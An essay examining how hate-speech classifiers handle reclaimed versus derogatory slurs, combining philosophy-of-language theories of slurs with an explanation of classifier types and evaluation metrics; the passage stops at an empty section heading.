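# Can harm classifiers tell reclaimed slurs from derogatory ones?

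## Slurs, reclaimed slurs and the classifiers that judge them

A slur is a word that conventionally derogates people for belonging to a group, such as one defined by race, religion or sexual orientation. Members of the group sometimes use the word among themselves with pride or affection, which linguists and philosophers call reclamation. Social media platforms and news sites ban hateful language and rely on software to find it. That software has to handle both uses, but the difference between them often depends on information that isn't in the text.

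In a constructed example, two men write the same post, "Nothing but f-words in this bar tonight", where the f-word is the slur for gay men. A gay man sends it to his friends while enjoying an evening at a gay bar, and a straight man posts it after walking into the same bar by mistake. The gay man's post is a joke among people who share the label, and deleting it silences someone whom a rule against hate speech is supposed to protect. The straight man's post expresses contempt for everyone in the room, and a platform that bans attacks on people for their sexual orientation has good reason to remove it. Real cases are less clear-cut, since some gay men would object to the friendly version too.

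### Use, reclaimed use and mention

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* describes slurs as symbols "designed by convention to derogate" their targets. On this account, the convention makes a slur derogatory, whatever the speaker feels. Someone who says he loves Italians but uses a slur for them has still derogated them. A slur can also derogate without offending anyone. The n-word at a Ku Klux Klan rally derogates Black people even if none are there to hear it.

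A derogatory use of a slur disparages its target, whoever the speaker is. A reclaimed use expresses pride, solidarity or friendship, and usually comes from a member of the group the slur targets (the in-group; everyone else is the out-group). Because a gay man can also use the f-word with contempt for another gay man, an author's membership of the in-group is evidence that a use is reclaimed but doesn't prove it.

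The philosopher Robin Jeshion, in *Pride and Prejudiced* (2020), distinguished two main kinds of reclamation. In pride reclamation, group members publicly present the word as an acceptable name for the group, and outsiders may then use it too. In insular reclamation, members use the word to express camaraderie with each other, and outsiders still may not use it.

People also mention slurs without applying them to anyone, as when a man quotes the word a stranger shouted at him on the bus. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, direct quotation keeps the speaker from derogating anyone, but an indirect report often doesn't. For example, "Eric said that a b-word ran for president" makes the speaker sound as if he shares Eric's view of women.

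Classifiers can also misjudge text that quotes hate speech to challenge it. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), a study of general language models as hate speech classifiers, found that MiniMax misjudged 27 of 173 such test items. In its written rationales, the model identified the quotation but still counted the quoted words against the text.

### How "queer" and the n-word ended up in different places

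"Queer" meant strange or odd long before it referred to sexuality. According to *A Queer Revolution* (Brontsema, 2004), some men in New York in the 1910s and 1920s called themselves queer to distinguish themselves from the more effeminate "fairies". By the Second World War "gay" had displaced it, and younger men heard "queer" as an insult. It was a common term of abuse in 1990, when members of the AIDS activist group ACT UP founded an organisation and named it Queer Nation because they wanted a confrontational word. *Slur Reclamation* (Jusińska, 2021) describes the flyers, headed "Queers Read This", that activists handed out at that year's Pride parade in New York.

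The wider public took up "queer" but dropped most of its confrontational tone. Television programmes used it as a fashionable synonym for "gay", universities began to offer queer studies, and today it is mostly an umbrella term for people who are not heterosexual, or whose gender differs from the one assigned to them at birth. Outsiders can use it in that sense without offending most people. But Brontsema found that people kept using it as an insult throughout, and that opposition to reclaiming it came largely from an older generation who had been insulted with it.

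The n-word entered English in the sixteenth century from the Spanish and Portuguese word for "black", at first as a fairly neutral term. Accounts differ on when it became a slur. Jusińska, following the linguist Jacquelyn Rahman, dates this to the nineteenth century, during the campaign to abolish slavery. Brontsema cites the linguist Geneva Smitherman, who argues that white speakers didn't distinguish it from "negro" until the twentieth century.

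Enslaved Africans, meanwhile, used the word among themselves for a person engaged in the struggle to survive, and a sense of solidarity grew out of that. In African American English, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak, the word used this way ends in a vowel with no "r". Hip-hop artists and their listeners spread it much more widely in the last decades of the twentieth century, spelled with a final "-a".

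Outsiders have learned to recognise the friendly meaning of the n-word, but they still don't have permission to use it. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) write in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* that the word is still taboo in professional and social life, that people have lost their jobs over it, and that white supremacists still use it as a weapon. Many Black people reject the reclaimed use too. The "-a" spelling helps somewhat to distinguish the uses, but anyone can type it. Smitherman listed seven senses of that spelling among Black speakers, including "close friend" and an admiring term for a rebellious man, but also one that is derogatory.

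According to Chance and colleagues, the f-word still carries a heavy stigma, while people of every gender use the b-word for both friendship and hate, and companies have put it in the names of restaurants and a lip balm. The speaker's identity therefore matters more for some words than for others. A moderator who knows nothing about the author can probably judge most posts containing "queer" from the surrounding words, but will have a much harder time with the n-word.

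### From a post to a decision

A harm classifier is a model that scores or labels text as harmful, for example as hate speech. Developers traditionally build one by collecting posts and paying annotators to label each post hateful or harmless. Training then adjusts the model to match those labels as closely as possible. If the annotators marked nearly every post with the f-word as hateful, the model will tend to give a high score to the word itself. The model gives each new post a score, usually between 0 and 1. A score above a threshold chosen by the operator triggers an action, such as deleting the post, warning its author or sending it to a human moderator.

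Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores comments for "toxicity", which Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as rude, unreasonable or disrespectful commenting that is likely to make someone leave a conversation. The example comment in Google's *Get started with Perspective API* scores 0.9. An early plugin from Coral, which makes comment software for news sites, rejected anything above 0.8 by default, so it would have rejected that comment.

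A Perspective score of 0.9 does not mean that a comment is "very toxic" or that nine people in ten would object to it, according to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, a mix unlike any real comment section, and researchers who used the service often picked their thresholds ad hoc. A lower threshold catches more derogatory posts but also more harmless ones.

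No threshold can separate the two posts from the bar, because Perspective scores only the text of a post, without information about its author or audience. Both posts get the same score, so the software removes both or keeps both, and one of the decisions is wrong. The best available policy for identical texts is to go with the more common use. If seven in ten people who post that sentence mean it with contempt, deleting it every time wrongly removes the posts of the three who don't.

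Scoring services such as Perspective are the oldest of three kinds of classifier now in use. The operator sends text and gets back a score for each of a fixed set of attributes, such as insult, threat and identity attack. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective, which closes at the end of 2026, handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Operators can adjust the score threshold, but they cannot change how Perspective defines toxicity or tell the model who is speaking.

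A guard model is a language model fine-tuned, or trained further, to label text as safe or unsafe under a list of harms. Operators often use one to check both users' messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies. The model typically outputs a label and a category, such as "unsafe, hate". It can process a whole conversation, which may contain clues that a single sentence lacks, but what it labels as hate depends largely on the training examples its developers chose.

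The newest approach needs no special training. An operator gives a general language model the text to be judged and a policy prompt, a set of moderation rules in ordinary language. The rules can include an exception for reclaimed slurs, and the prompt can include facts about the author if the platform has them. Whether the model applies the exception correctly has to be tested. A guard model or general model given only the post is also a text-only classifier, and has the same trouble with the bar.

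### Counting the mistakes

Researchers compare classifiers using a few summary statistics, all of which can hide how the classifiers treat reclaimed slurs. Imagine 1,000 posts that people have labelled correctly. The only hateful ones are 100 posts that use slurs in a derogatory way. Another 20 contain reclaimed slurs, and the remaining 880 are harmless posts of other kinds.

| Kind of post | Posts | Flagged as hateful | Not flagged |
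|---|---|---|---|
| Derogatory use | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Reclaimed use | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Other harmless | 880 | 10 | 870 |
| Total | 1,000 | 120 | 880 |

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct. The classifier flagged 90 hateful posts and left 870 harmless ones alone, so its accuracy is 96%. A classifier that never flagged anything would still score 90%, because 90% of the posts are harmless.

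Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, here 90 of 120, or 75%. The other 30 flagged posts are false positives, harmless posts flagged as harmful. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one class, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either of them is low. It is 0.82 for the hateful class and 0.98 for the harmless class. Macro-F1 is the average of these two scores, 0.90, and counts each class equally regardless of how many posts it contains.

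Cohen's kappa measures how much two sets of labels agree beyond chance. Here the human annotators label 10% of posts hateful and the classifier flags 12%. If their labels were independent, they would agree on "hateful" for 1.2% of posts (0.10 × 0.12) and on "harmless" for 79.2% (0.90 × 0.88), a total of 80.4%. They actually agree on 96%. Kappa divides the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement, (0.96 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), which gives 0.80. The classifier that never flags anything has a kappa of 0, despite its 90% accuracy.

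Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for any number of annotators, even if some skipped some posts, so researchers often use it to check whether people agree with one another. It is calculated by dividing the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance, then subtracting the result from 1. The chance estimate comes from everyone's pooled labels. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and a negative value means that people disagree more than they would at random. If we treat the classifier and the human labels as two annotators, the observed disagreement is 4%, the expected disagreement is 19.6%, and alpha is also 0.80.

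The classifier has 96% accuracy, a macro-F1 of 0.90 and a kappa of 0.80, yet it has flagged every reclaimed post. Fixing that fault completely would raise accuracy only from 96% to 98%, because reclaimed posts are 2% of the sample. The modest precision is a hint that something is wrong, but someone has to count the reclaimed posts separately to find out whose posts are being removed.

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* reports that the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people, against at most 3.6% for any other group. Of the 13 errors on statements about Black people, 8 involved reclaimed slurs. The paper attributes the gap to the make-up of the test, because only some groups have reclaimed slurs among their items, and the gap shrinks towards zero when the wording is the same for every group. That is a fair argument against the idea that GLM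 is harsher on any mention of Black people, but Black users who write reclaimed slurs would still have their posts taken down.

*HateCheck* (2020), a set of functional tests for hate speech models, has a separate category for reclaimed slurs. The researchers asked members of the relevant groups, from their personal networks, whether the test cases were valid and realistic reclaimed uses, and those members accepted all of them. The category includes "queer", the f-word, the b-word and the "-a" form of the n-word. Outsiders can now use "queer" but mostly can't use the other words, and a single pass rate for the category wouldn't show whether a model did well on "queer" while failing on the n-word.

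## Semantic and pragmatic theories of slurs

The gay man and the straight man who posted "Nothing but f-words in this bar tonight" typed the same words, but philosophers of language disagree about whether the words had the same meaning. Semantics is the study of what words conventionally mean, and pragmatics is the study of what people convey by using them in a particular situation. On a semantic theory, the contempt in the straight man's post comes from the meaning of the f-word, while on a pragmatic theory, readers infer it from his choice of that word. Both theories have to explain why the gay man's post doesn't convey contempt.

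Reclaimed slurs are hard to explain because a slur usually stays derogatory whatever sentence a speaker puts it in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if someone uses a slur for Jews to say that Ben isn't Jewish, this corrects a mistake about Ben but still expresses contempt for Jews. Ordinary insults work differently, since "Steve is not a bastard" insults nobody. *The Challenge from Non-Derogatory Uses of Slurs* (Cepollaro and Zeman, 2020) describes experiments in which people found a speaker less offensive for reporting that Mary had called Lila a slur than for calling Lila the slur directly, but still somewhat offensive. Reclaimed use is a rare exception, and a theory built to explain why slurs stay derogatory can wrongly imply that reclamation is impossible.

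### Hom: a false claim inside the word

The philosopher Christopher Hom argued in 2008 that anyone who applies a slur to a person makes a complicated and false claim about them. Ritchie (2017), in *Social Identity, Indexicality, and the Appropriation of Slurs*, sets out his formula, which in simplified form is:

X deserves treatment p₁, …, pₙ, because X has traits d₁, …, dₙ, because X is an N.

N is the group, the d's are stereotypes about it, and the p's are the kinds of mistreatment that the stereotypes supposedly justify. Hom's example was a slur for Chinese people. Calling someone by it means claiming, among other things, that they should face tougher college admissions and be kept out of management because they are devious and good at laundering, all because they are Chinese.

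Racist institutions, rather than the speaker's own opinions, determine what goes into the formula, through the stereotypes they spread and the discrimination they practise. A bigot may know very little of this content. Hom (2025), in *Inflammatory Content*, compares slurs with "water", which people can use competently without knowing any chemistry. He needs the comparison to answer the philosophers Una Stojnić and Ernest Lepore, who object that a bigot can reject any stereotype on the list ("I hate them, but not for that") and still use the slur competently. Hom admits that slurs differ from words for natural substances and that the comparison needs a longer defence. *Slurs, Pejoratives, and Hate Speech* (Popa-Wyatt, 2020) reports that Hom and Robert May later developed a simpler formula that doesn't depend on a list: the person ought to be judged morally worse for belonging to the group.

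Under either formula, the straight man's post is false even if every customer in the bar is gay, because nobody deserves contempt for being gay. Hom counts this in his theory's favour. He argues that if a slur meant the same as the neutral term, "all African Americans are n-words" would be as true as "all African Americans are African Americans".

In 2008 Hom wrote that reclamation changes a slur's meaning for use within the group. He now prefers a pragmatic explanation, which he calls "semantic protest", in which the word keeps its vile meaning. When the gay man applies the word to a crowd that includes himself and his friends, he is literally claiming that they all deserve contempt. That would make sense if he hated himself, had absorbed other people's homophobia, or was making a bad joke. Friends who can rule those out conclude that he is defying the ideology behind the word by making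 himself a target of it. To interpret such a use under this theory, a reader would need to know whether the author belongs to the crowd he is describing and whether anything suggests self-hatred.

### Expressivism: contempt as part of the word

Many philosophers think that a slur expresses an attitude rather than making a claim, much as "ouch" expresses pain without describing it. On the simplest version of this view, expressivism, a slur has no other meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that slurs also classify people. Someone who calls an Italian by a slur for Hispanic people is being insulting and also makes a factual mistake, which would be impossible if the slur only expressed an attitude.

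Most expressivists therefore combine a description with an attitude. For Paul Saka, a speaker who uses a slur for Germans about Nietzsche expresses both the belief that Nietzsche was German and hostility toward Germans. In Robin Jeshion's 2013 version, a slur has the meaning of the neutral term and also expresses contempt for people because they belong to the group. The straight man's post then means "There's nobody but gay men in this bar tonight" and expresses contempt for gay men. If the customers are all gay men, Jeshion can accept that the sentence is true, whereas Hom would call it false. Mark Richard won't call it true or false. He thinks that anyone who calls it true also endorses the straight man's representation of gay men as despicable.

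Expressivists hold that a slur expresses contempt by convention, whatever the speaker feels, so the gay man's own lack of contempt can't make his post friendly. If the post is friendly, the convention must have changed. Jeshion held that "queer" became ambiguous in this way, keeping its old use and gaining another without the contempt. To work out which use an author intended, a reader would look at what separates any two senses of a word, such as the topic, the tone and the relationship between the people talking.

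The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also asks why some slurs are so much worse than others if all of them express contempt. Saka answers that the words have different histories. The encyclopedia objects that if history explains the difference, the attitude has nothing left to explain. That doesn't seem to follow. A history of slavery and lynching could be why the n-word came to express more extreme contempt, and the contempt would still be what a listener hears.

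### Camp, Nunberg and Bolinger: what the choice of word signals

The philosophers Elisabeth Camp and Renée Jorgensen Bolinger and the linguist Geoffrey Nunberg all treat a slur as a signal about the person who uses it, but they differ over what it signals.

Camp argues that a speaker who uses a slur signals allegiance to a derogatory perspective on the group. A perspective is a way of thinking rather than a particular belief. It makes some traits seem more important than others and comes with a tendency to feel a certain way about them. This helps explain why denying that Ben is Jewish doesn't remove the derogation. The speaker has changed his mind about Ben but still looks at Jews in the same way. Popa-Wyatt classes Camp's theory as semantic, although it has much in common with pragmatic theories.

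On this view, the straight man's post shows that he sees gay men as a contemptible type and expects his readers to see them that way too. The gay man's friends know that he doesn't, so they have little reason to take his use of the word as a sign of allegiance to that perspective. For his use to become routine, the group would have to associate the word with a different perspective, in which being gay is something to enjoy together. The best evidence of which perspective an author holds would be how he talks about gay men the rest of the time.

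In Nunberg's view, the f-word is contemptuous because bigots are the people who say it, not because of its definition. Someone who uses it where "gay men" would do is speaking in the bigots' voice and affiliating himself with them. *Let's Not Worry about the Reclamation Worry* (Cepollaro, 2017) reports that Nunberg calls this a "ventriloquistic" implicature. (An implicature is something a speaker conveys without stating it.) *Call me by my name* (Bianchi, 2024) quotes Nunberg's view that a slur can be more threatening than any statement of one person's opinion. The straight man's post is unpleasant partly because it reminds gay readers how many other people talk like that.

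If a word gets its force from its users, reclamation needs a second set of users. Gay men begin to say the f-word to each other, the habit spreads, and eventually people recognise it as theirs. A gay man who uses the word then affiliates himself with other gay men. A straight man can't do this, because readers who know him will associate him with the word's more familiar users, who say it as an insult. To tell the two uses apart, a reader would need to know which circles the writer moves in and whom he was writing for.

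Bolinger's theory concerns the choice between a slur and its neutral alternative. The straight man could have written "gay men", so by choosing the f-word he endorses, or at least appears comfortable with, the attitudes that people associate with it. But what this choice reveals depends on the company. If the gay man's friends routinely call each other f-words, the word is simply how they talk when they're relaxed, and "There are only gay men in this bar" would sound oddly formal. The useful evidence is therefore what the author and his friends normally call themselves.

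In later work, which Cepollaro and Zeman summarise, Bolinger considered words that only some members of a community regard as slurs. She argues that the two sides may be using different variants of the same language, so neither is mistaken about what the word means. People who know that others hear the word as a slur still have strong moral reasons to avoid it. This fits the argument over "queer" well, between younger activists and older people who had heard it mainly as abuse.

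Speakers can usually cancel a signal, but slurs resist this, as Popa-Wyatt notes, which is a difficulty for all signalling theories. Someone who says "Some of the guests were sober" can add "in fact, all of them were", and nobody will think that any guests were drunk. But the straight man can't make his post harmless by adding that he has nothing against gay people. Perhaps the best reply is Nunberg's, that a disclaimer can change what readers think of one man's opinions but not who else uses the word.

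### Jeshion: new meanings by two routes

A theory of what a slur means doesn't by itself explain how that meaning changes. In *Pride and Prejudiced*, Jeshion argues that reclaimed slurs become polysemous, having several related meanings, as "mouse" can refer to an animal or a computer device. Jusińska describes the change in four stages: a word has established conventions, some speakers use it in a new way, others imitate them, and a new convention forms that either replaces the old one or exists alongside it.

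Pride reclamation and insular reclamation reach that end differently. In pride reclamation, speakers use the word sincerely and make their pride obvious through their other words, tone, bearing and willingness to be seen. Queer Nation did all of this in public with the chant "We're here! We're Queer! Get used to it!" When group members present the word as their name, they tacitly authorise everyone else to call them by it.

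Insular reclamation begins with irony. Friends call each other by the slur as a mock insult, often without any political aim, and the joke works because everyone knows the insult isn't serious. As more people do it, the irony wears off and the word becomes a conventional way to express camaraderie. If the f-word has reached this stage among the gay man's friends, they don't have to work out that he is joking, just as people understand "click the mouse" without thinking about rodents. His post means that the bar is full of gay men and he is glad to be one of them. Outsiders aren't invited to join in, since the camaraderie is between people who have faced the same discrimination.

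### Bianchi: echoing the insult

Claudia Bianchi proposed in 2014 that a reclaimed use doesn't require a new meaning. She relied on relevance theory, Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's account of communication, which treats irony as a kind of echo. Someone who says "Lovely weather" in a downpour is echoing a hopeful thought that somebody had, or might have had, and showing by their tone that they think it was foolish.

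In Bianchi's example, two gay friends, Al and Bob, are discussing a new colleague, Tom, and Al says he is sure that Tom is an f-word. Al echoes the social norm that gay men deserve contempt and makes clear that he rejects it. But he also seems to assert that Tom is gay. Bianchi holds that Al commits himself only to this neutral claim and attributes the derogatory part to the people he is mocking.

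The gay man's post works the same way. He sincerely reports that everyone in the bar is gay, and he echoes what someone like the straight man would think on walking in. This succeeds only if his readers recognise that he is distancing himself from the insult. His being gay is strong evidence of that, but it isn't part of what the word means, and other evidence could also show it. In a bar, his friends could hear his voice and see him grin. Readers of a post have fewer cues, so they depend more on knowing who wrote it.

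Jeshion objects that an ironic use leaves the insulting meaning unchanged, just as saying "Lovely weather" in the rain doesn't change the meaning of "lovely". If reclamation were only irony, it would be hard to explain why a university would have a queer studies department. Bianchi accepts that the reclamation of "gay" and "queer" is complete and that the words no longer depend on an echo. She suggests that widespread echoing can eventually change a word's meaning, but doesn't explain how.

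Ritchie disagrees with Bianchi about friends who use slurs with no political purpose. People have long called each other "jackass" affectionately, but the word has never acquired a positive meaning. Ritchie concludes that joking isn't enough, and that slurs can be reclaimed because they are part of a history of oppression, which speakers push back against when they joke. This may explain why a new meaning catches on, but it doesn't show that a speaker joking with friends is making a political statement. His friends can understand him even if he isn't.

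### Jusińska: from echo to new meaning

Jusińska argues that Bianchi and Jeshion are describing different stages of the same process. Her combined view has six:

1. The slur has its derogatory meaning.
2. Members of the group echo the insult to mock or condemn it.
3. They begin to identify themselves with the echo, which starts a new convention.
4. Other members imitate them, and the convention becomes secure within the group.
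5. Outsiders notice it. They may adopt the new meaning, recognise it without adopting it, or turn it into something else.
6. Several meanings coexist, or a new one replaces the old.

The important difference between Jusińska and Jeshion is at stage three. Jeshion holds that group members adopt a word whose value they have reversed, while Jusińska holds that they adopt the mockery, so some of the anger stays in the word. The "Queers Read This" flyer of 1990 supports Jusińska. Popa-Wyatt, in *Reclamation*, quotes a passage in which the activists call "queer" a "sly and ironic weapon" to steal from homophobes, and say they chose it partly as a reminder of how the rest of the world sees them. This is hard to reconcile with Jeshion's claim that pride reclamation is direct, sincere and often free of mockery. The anger disappeared at stage five, when outsiders took up "queer" as a fairly neutral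 label. Jusińska suggests that allies often noticed that the word was no longer an insult but missed that it also challenged them.

The process can stall at any stage and move at different speeds in different groups. One circle of gay friends may use the f-word so habitually that nobody hears any irony, while another still uses it as a sharp joke and a third hates it. The word in the gay man's post could therefore be an echo to one reader and an ordinary friendly word to another. To tell which he meant, a reader would have to know how far the process had gone in his circle.

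Experiments have studied the effects of reclamation, but they don't test these theories against each other. Popa-Wyatt describes studies by the psychologist Adam Galinsky and colleagues in which people felt more powerful after labelling themselves with a slur. Observers also saw them and their group as more powerful, and afterwards thought less badly of the word. The effects didn't appear with "woman" or "straight", or with labels such as "Nazi" whose stigma people think is deserved. The results show that self-labelling can weaken a stigma, but people might respond this way whether they interpreted the slur as an echo or as having a new meaning. Jusińska says her view still needs testing through linguistic analysis and experiments.

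### The reclamation worry

If a reclaimed slur has acquired a harmless meaning, it isn't obvious why outsiders can't use it with that meaning, just as anyone can use "bank" to mean the side of a river. Anderson and Lepore (2011), in *Slurring Words*, raised this objection to theories that treat reclaimed slurs as ambiguous, asking "why can't a speaker opt to use a slur non-offensively?" Their own prohibitionist view is that slurs offend because they are forbidden words, whatever they mean.

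Jeshion's account of insular reclamation partly answers this by explaining why group members would object to an outsider using the word. But objecting to someone's words doesn't usually change what the words mean. If a well-meaning straight man calls his gay friends the f-word, he might have said something friendly that he had no right to say, or failed to say anything friendly.

Ritchie argues that he fails, and that grammar explains why. Her example is "I'm going out with my b-words tonight." She uses the idea of a conventional implicature, a suggestion that a word carries without affecting whether the sentence is true. For instance, "poor but honest" suggests that poor people are usually dishonest, though it is true of exactly the same people as "poor and honest." On both readings of Ritchie's sentence, the speaker states that she is going out with her women friends. The b-word adds that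 they are despicable for being women on the derogatory reading, and "We women are laudable for being women" on the reclaimed one.

The word "we" explains why only group members can use the reclaimed meaning. A speaker can only use "we" for a group that she belongs to, and "we women" requires a group of women. So a man who tries to use the reclaimed meaning is like a man who says "We women get paid less than men." His attempt fails, and listeners take him to mean the derogatory version or to have said something defective. In the bar example, the gay man's post would suggest something like "We gay men are great". The straight man can't convey this with the f-word, even if he feels warmly toward gay men.

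Ritchie chose "we" over "I" because a woman with a low opinion of herself can still use the b-word with affection for women in general. "We" allows the speaker to be an exception, as when a woman says that "we" earn less than men even though she is the best-paid person at her firm.

Some outsiders also seem able to use a slur without giving offense. Ritchie cites the legal scholar Randall Kennedy, who thinks that some friendships between a Black person and a white person entitle the white friend to use the n-word between the two of them. Ritchie offers two possible explanations. The white friend may have "insider status" and count as a member of the group for that conversation. Or he may have literally used the derogatory meaning, but everyone present knows that he meant to express solidarity.

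Bianca Cepollaro replies that none of this grammar is necessary. She points out that social relationships restrict the use of other ambiguous words too. The Italian pronoun "lei" can mean "she" or a formal "you", so "Lei gradisce del tè?" can mean either "Would she like some tea?" or "Would you like some tea?" A listener relies on how formal the relationship is to tell which is meant. A speaker on first-name terms with the listener can't easily use "lei" to mean "you", but nobody concludes from this that the word contains a hidden statement about the speaker's social position.

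The comparison with the Italian formal "lei" shows that who the speaker is can affect which meaning is available, even when the word's meaning doesn't specify anything about the speaker. But the comparison is limited. Any Italian speaker can use the formal "lei" with some listeners, whereas a straight man is straight whoever he is talking to. A mistake with "lei" is also merely awkward.

Cepollaro thinks reclaimed use depends on the speaker's "authoritativeness", or how readily an audience will believe that the speaker rejects the bigotry and feels solidarity with the group. Membership is one of the safest ways to be authoritative. She imagines two gay men, John and Peter, whose friend Bob hears each of them use a homophobic slur for someone they all know. John has campaigned against homophobia all his life. Peter has told almost nobody that he is gay and avoids discussing gay rights. Cepollaro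 expects Bob to hear John's use as reclaimed and to feel uneasy about Peter's, although both men belong to the group. She also notes that gay men can sometimes use the b-word in a reclaimed way when other men can't.

Cepollaro's strongest point is that Ritchie already needs something like authoritativeness to explain insider status. If the audience's trust can make an outsider's use acceptable, it can also explain why insiders' uses are acceptable. Her other objection, that a scholar can talk about "queer studies" without identifying as queer, is weaker because Ritchie explicitly limited her account to words whose positive meaning only the group can use. Cepollaro's explanation is simpler and covers more cases, but it is also vaguer, since authoritativeness depends on the speaker's experiences, beliefs and reputation, and she gives no rule for weighing them.

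Popa-Wyatt gives a different reason why outsiders fail. A person who uses a slur derogatorily takes a dominant role in the conversation and assigns the target a subordinate one. When a gay man calls himself or a friend the f-word, he doesn't fit the dominant role, so the attempt to subordinate misfires. Repeated misfires make possible a new act, in which group members give each other a powerful role. An outsider can't easily perform this act, because his use of the word so readily recalls the oppressor's role.

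Stojnić and Lepore have since pressed the worry further, arguing that outsiders can hardly ever make their good intentions clear, however favourable the situation, and that neither ambiguity nor echo explains this. Hom replies that a friendly explanation of an outsider's slur is less likely than others, because bigotry is common and some people enjoy saying a forbidden word under cover of a song lyric or a quotation. He also thinks the barrier is lower than Stojnić and Lepore suggest. People have told him that members of some Latino communities use the reclaimed n-word among African Americans without trouble, and he attributes this to their own experience of similar bigotry. This evidence is anecdotal, but if it's accurate, the restriction depends on what listeners find believable, as Cepollaro says, rather than on strict group membership.

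### What would settle the bar post

A few more words would sometimes help. If the post went on "and I've never felt so at home", the author would be counting himself as one of the crowd, which fits Ritchie's "we" and makes a friendly reading likely on the other theories too. If it went on "so we left", "we" would refer to people other than the crowd, and contempt would be more likely. Neither addition is conclusive, because the straight man might be sarcastic about feeling at home, and the gay man might have left only because he couldn't get a drink.

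If the author were known to be straight, Ritchie would rule out the reclaimed meaning unless he had insider status. If he were known to be gay, both readings would remain possible, since less conspicuous gay men used words such as the f-word for flamboyant gay men, perhaps sometimes with contempt, as Popa-Wyatt notes. Ritchie would then rely on the author's intentions, his tone, the topic and his relationship with his readers. Cepollaro would have asked for roughly the same evidence from the start.

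The theories disagree more sharply about a straight bartender who has worked in the bar for ten years and posts the same sentence. Ritchie must either count him as an insider or say that he slurred his customers without upsetting them. For Cepollaro, the customers' trust in him could be enough. Bianchi would ask whether everyone who reads the post can tell that he rejects the insult. His regulars probably can in a group chat, but strangers can also read a public post, and they have no reason to trust him.

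A post could still offend readers who were certain of the author's attitude. Davis and McCready (2020), in *The Instability of Slurs*, separate derogation from offence. Listeners decide whether a speaker is derogating anyone by inferring the speaker's attitudes and intentions. Offence comes from what the word itself brings to mind, including how people have treated the group in the past. An older gay man might know the author well, understand that the post was affectionate, and still be hurt by it because strangers used to shout that word at him in the street.

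## Prohibitionism, and what each theory asks a classifier to know

The f-word can hurt an older gay man even when he knows that the author meant it kindly. In *What Did You Call Me?* (2013), Luvell Anderson and Ernest Lepore coined the name "prohibitionism" for their view that slurs offend because edicts forbid their use, and never because of their meaning. On this view, even if the f-word and "gay man" meant exactly the same thing, the straight man's post about the bar would still offend, because he typed a forbidden word when a permitted one was available.

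### A list of forbidden words

Anderson and Lepore (2013), in *A Brief Essay on Slurs*, picture the edicts as a list, with the most offensive words at the top. This makes it easy to see why slurs offend even inside quotation marks. Quoting a word normally suspends its meaning, so a sentence about the word "ouch" doesn't express pain. If contempt were part of a slur's meaning, quotation marks should suspend that too, yet many editors refuse to print slurs even in quotations. A ban can cover every occurrence of a word, whatever its purpose. It can also cover a child who is scolded for blurting out a slur without understanding it.

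Prohibitionism may count too many uses of slurs as derogatory. Cepollaro and Zeman explain that, on prohibitionist views, reporting someone else's slur is always derogatory because the word keeps its force inside the report. Philosophers disagree about this, since the contempt might belong entirely to the original speaker. Antony (2025), in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, imagines a prosecutor who apologises to the court, explains that the exact words matter to a hate crime charge, and then quotes the attacker. The slur might still upset people, but Antony expects the feeling to differ from the one a hateful use would cause. A prohibitionist could add an exception for courtrooms, but the obvious reason for it is that the prosecutor isn't insulting anybody, which is a fact about what she is doing with the word.

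The list also allows two slurs for the same group to differ in severity, because one can be ranked higher than the other. Many theories of meaning have trouble with this, because a formula such as "despicable for being a woman" fits every slur for women equally well. But Anderson and Lepore leave open what determines a word's position, and until someone answers that, putting the n-word at the top of the list only restates that it is extremely offensive.

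Prohibitionism treats reclaimed use as an exemption from the ban on a slur. A gay man may use the f-word because he belongs to the group it targets, and a straight man may not. This account doesn't require the word to have a second meaning or anyone to detect irony. The exemption explains why the gay man's use is acceptable, but not why his friends also hear affection in it.

### Who issues the ban?

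As Antony describes the theory, people with the authority to do so must have declared the word taboo, but it is hard to say who they are. Her best example is the decline of "Negro", once the respectful term. Drawing on a history by the journalist Brian Palmer, she traces the change to a 1966 speech by the activist Stokely Carmichael, who argued that the term implied Black inferiority. More than two-thirds of Black Americans still preferred "Negro" in 1968, but by 1974 a majority preferred "black". The institutions with the most obvious power to ban a word were late to drop this one. The Associated Press and the *New York Times* did so during the 1970s, and the Supreme Court had largely stopped using it by the mid-1980s.

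A prohibitionist can reply that a community may forbid a word gradually, without anyone announcing it. That seems right, but the community presumably has reasons for forbidding it. People turned against "Negro" because Carmichael and others persuaded them that something was wrong with it. If a word is already objectionable before the ban, the ban can't be the original source of the offence.

Antony accepts the theory's claim that a slur is a word with a certain kind of history, but she doesn't think that a ban is needed as well. Typically, outsiders gave the group this name while they were oppressing it, and people who approve of the oppression still use it. Her view also allows for people who use a slur without knowing what it is. A neighbour once told Antony and her Jewish husband how he had bargained down a price, using a verb made from the word "Jew". His face changed as he said it, and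 he apologised profusely. Until then, he had never connected the verb with Jewish people.

Stone (2025), in *Articulations and associations*, argues that a ban can still add meaning once it exists, because breaking a known rule sends its own message, such as contempt for whoever made the rule or feelings too strong for polite language. He also points out that communities forbid different kinds of things. After the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russian authorities treated calling it a "war" as a political offence but continued to commemorate the "Great Patriotic War", so the word itself wasn't forbidden. In Thailand, wearing black on the king's birthday led to charges of insulting the monarchy, though no words were involved.

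On a social media platform, the company issues the ban because it writes the rules, but it still has to decide whether to forbid a word or an insult. A text-only classifier can enforce a ban on the word almost perfectly, but it will delete every reclaimed use. To enforce a ban on the insult, the classifier has to recognise when the word is being used as one.

### Why some speakers are exempt

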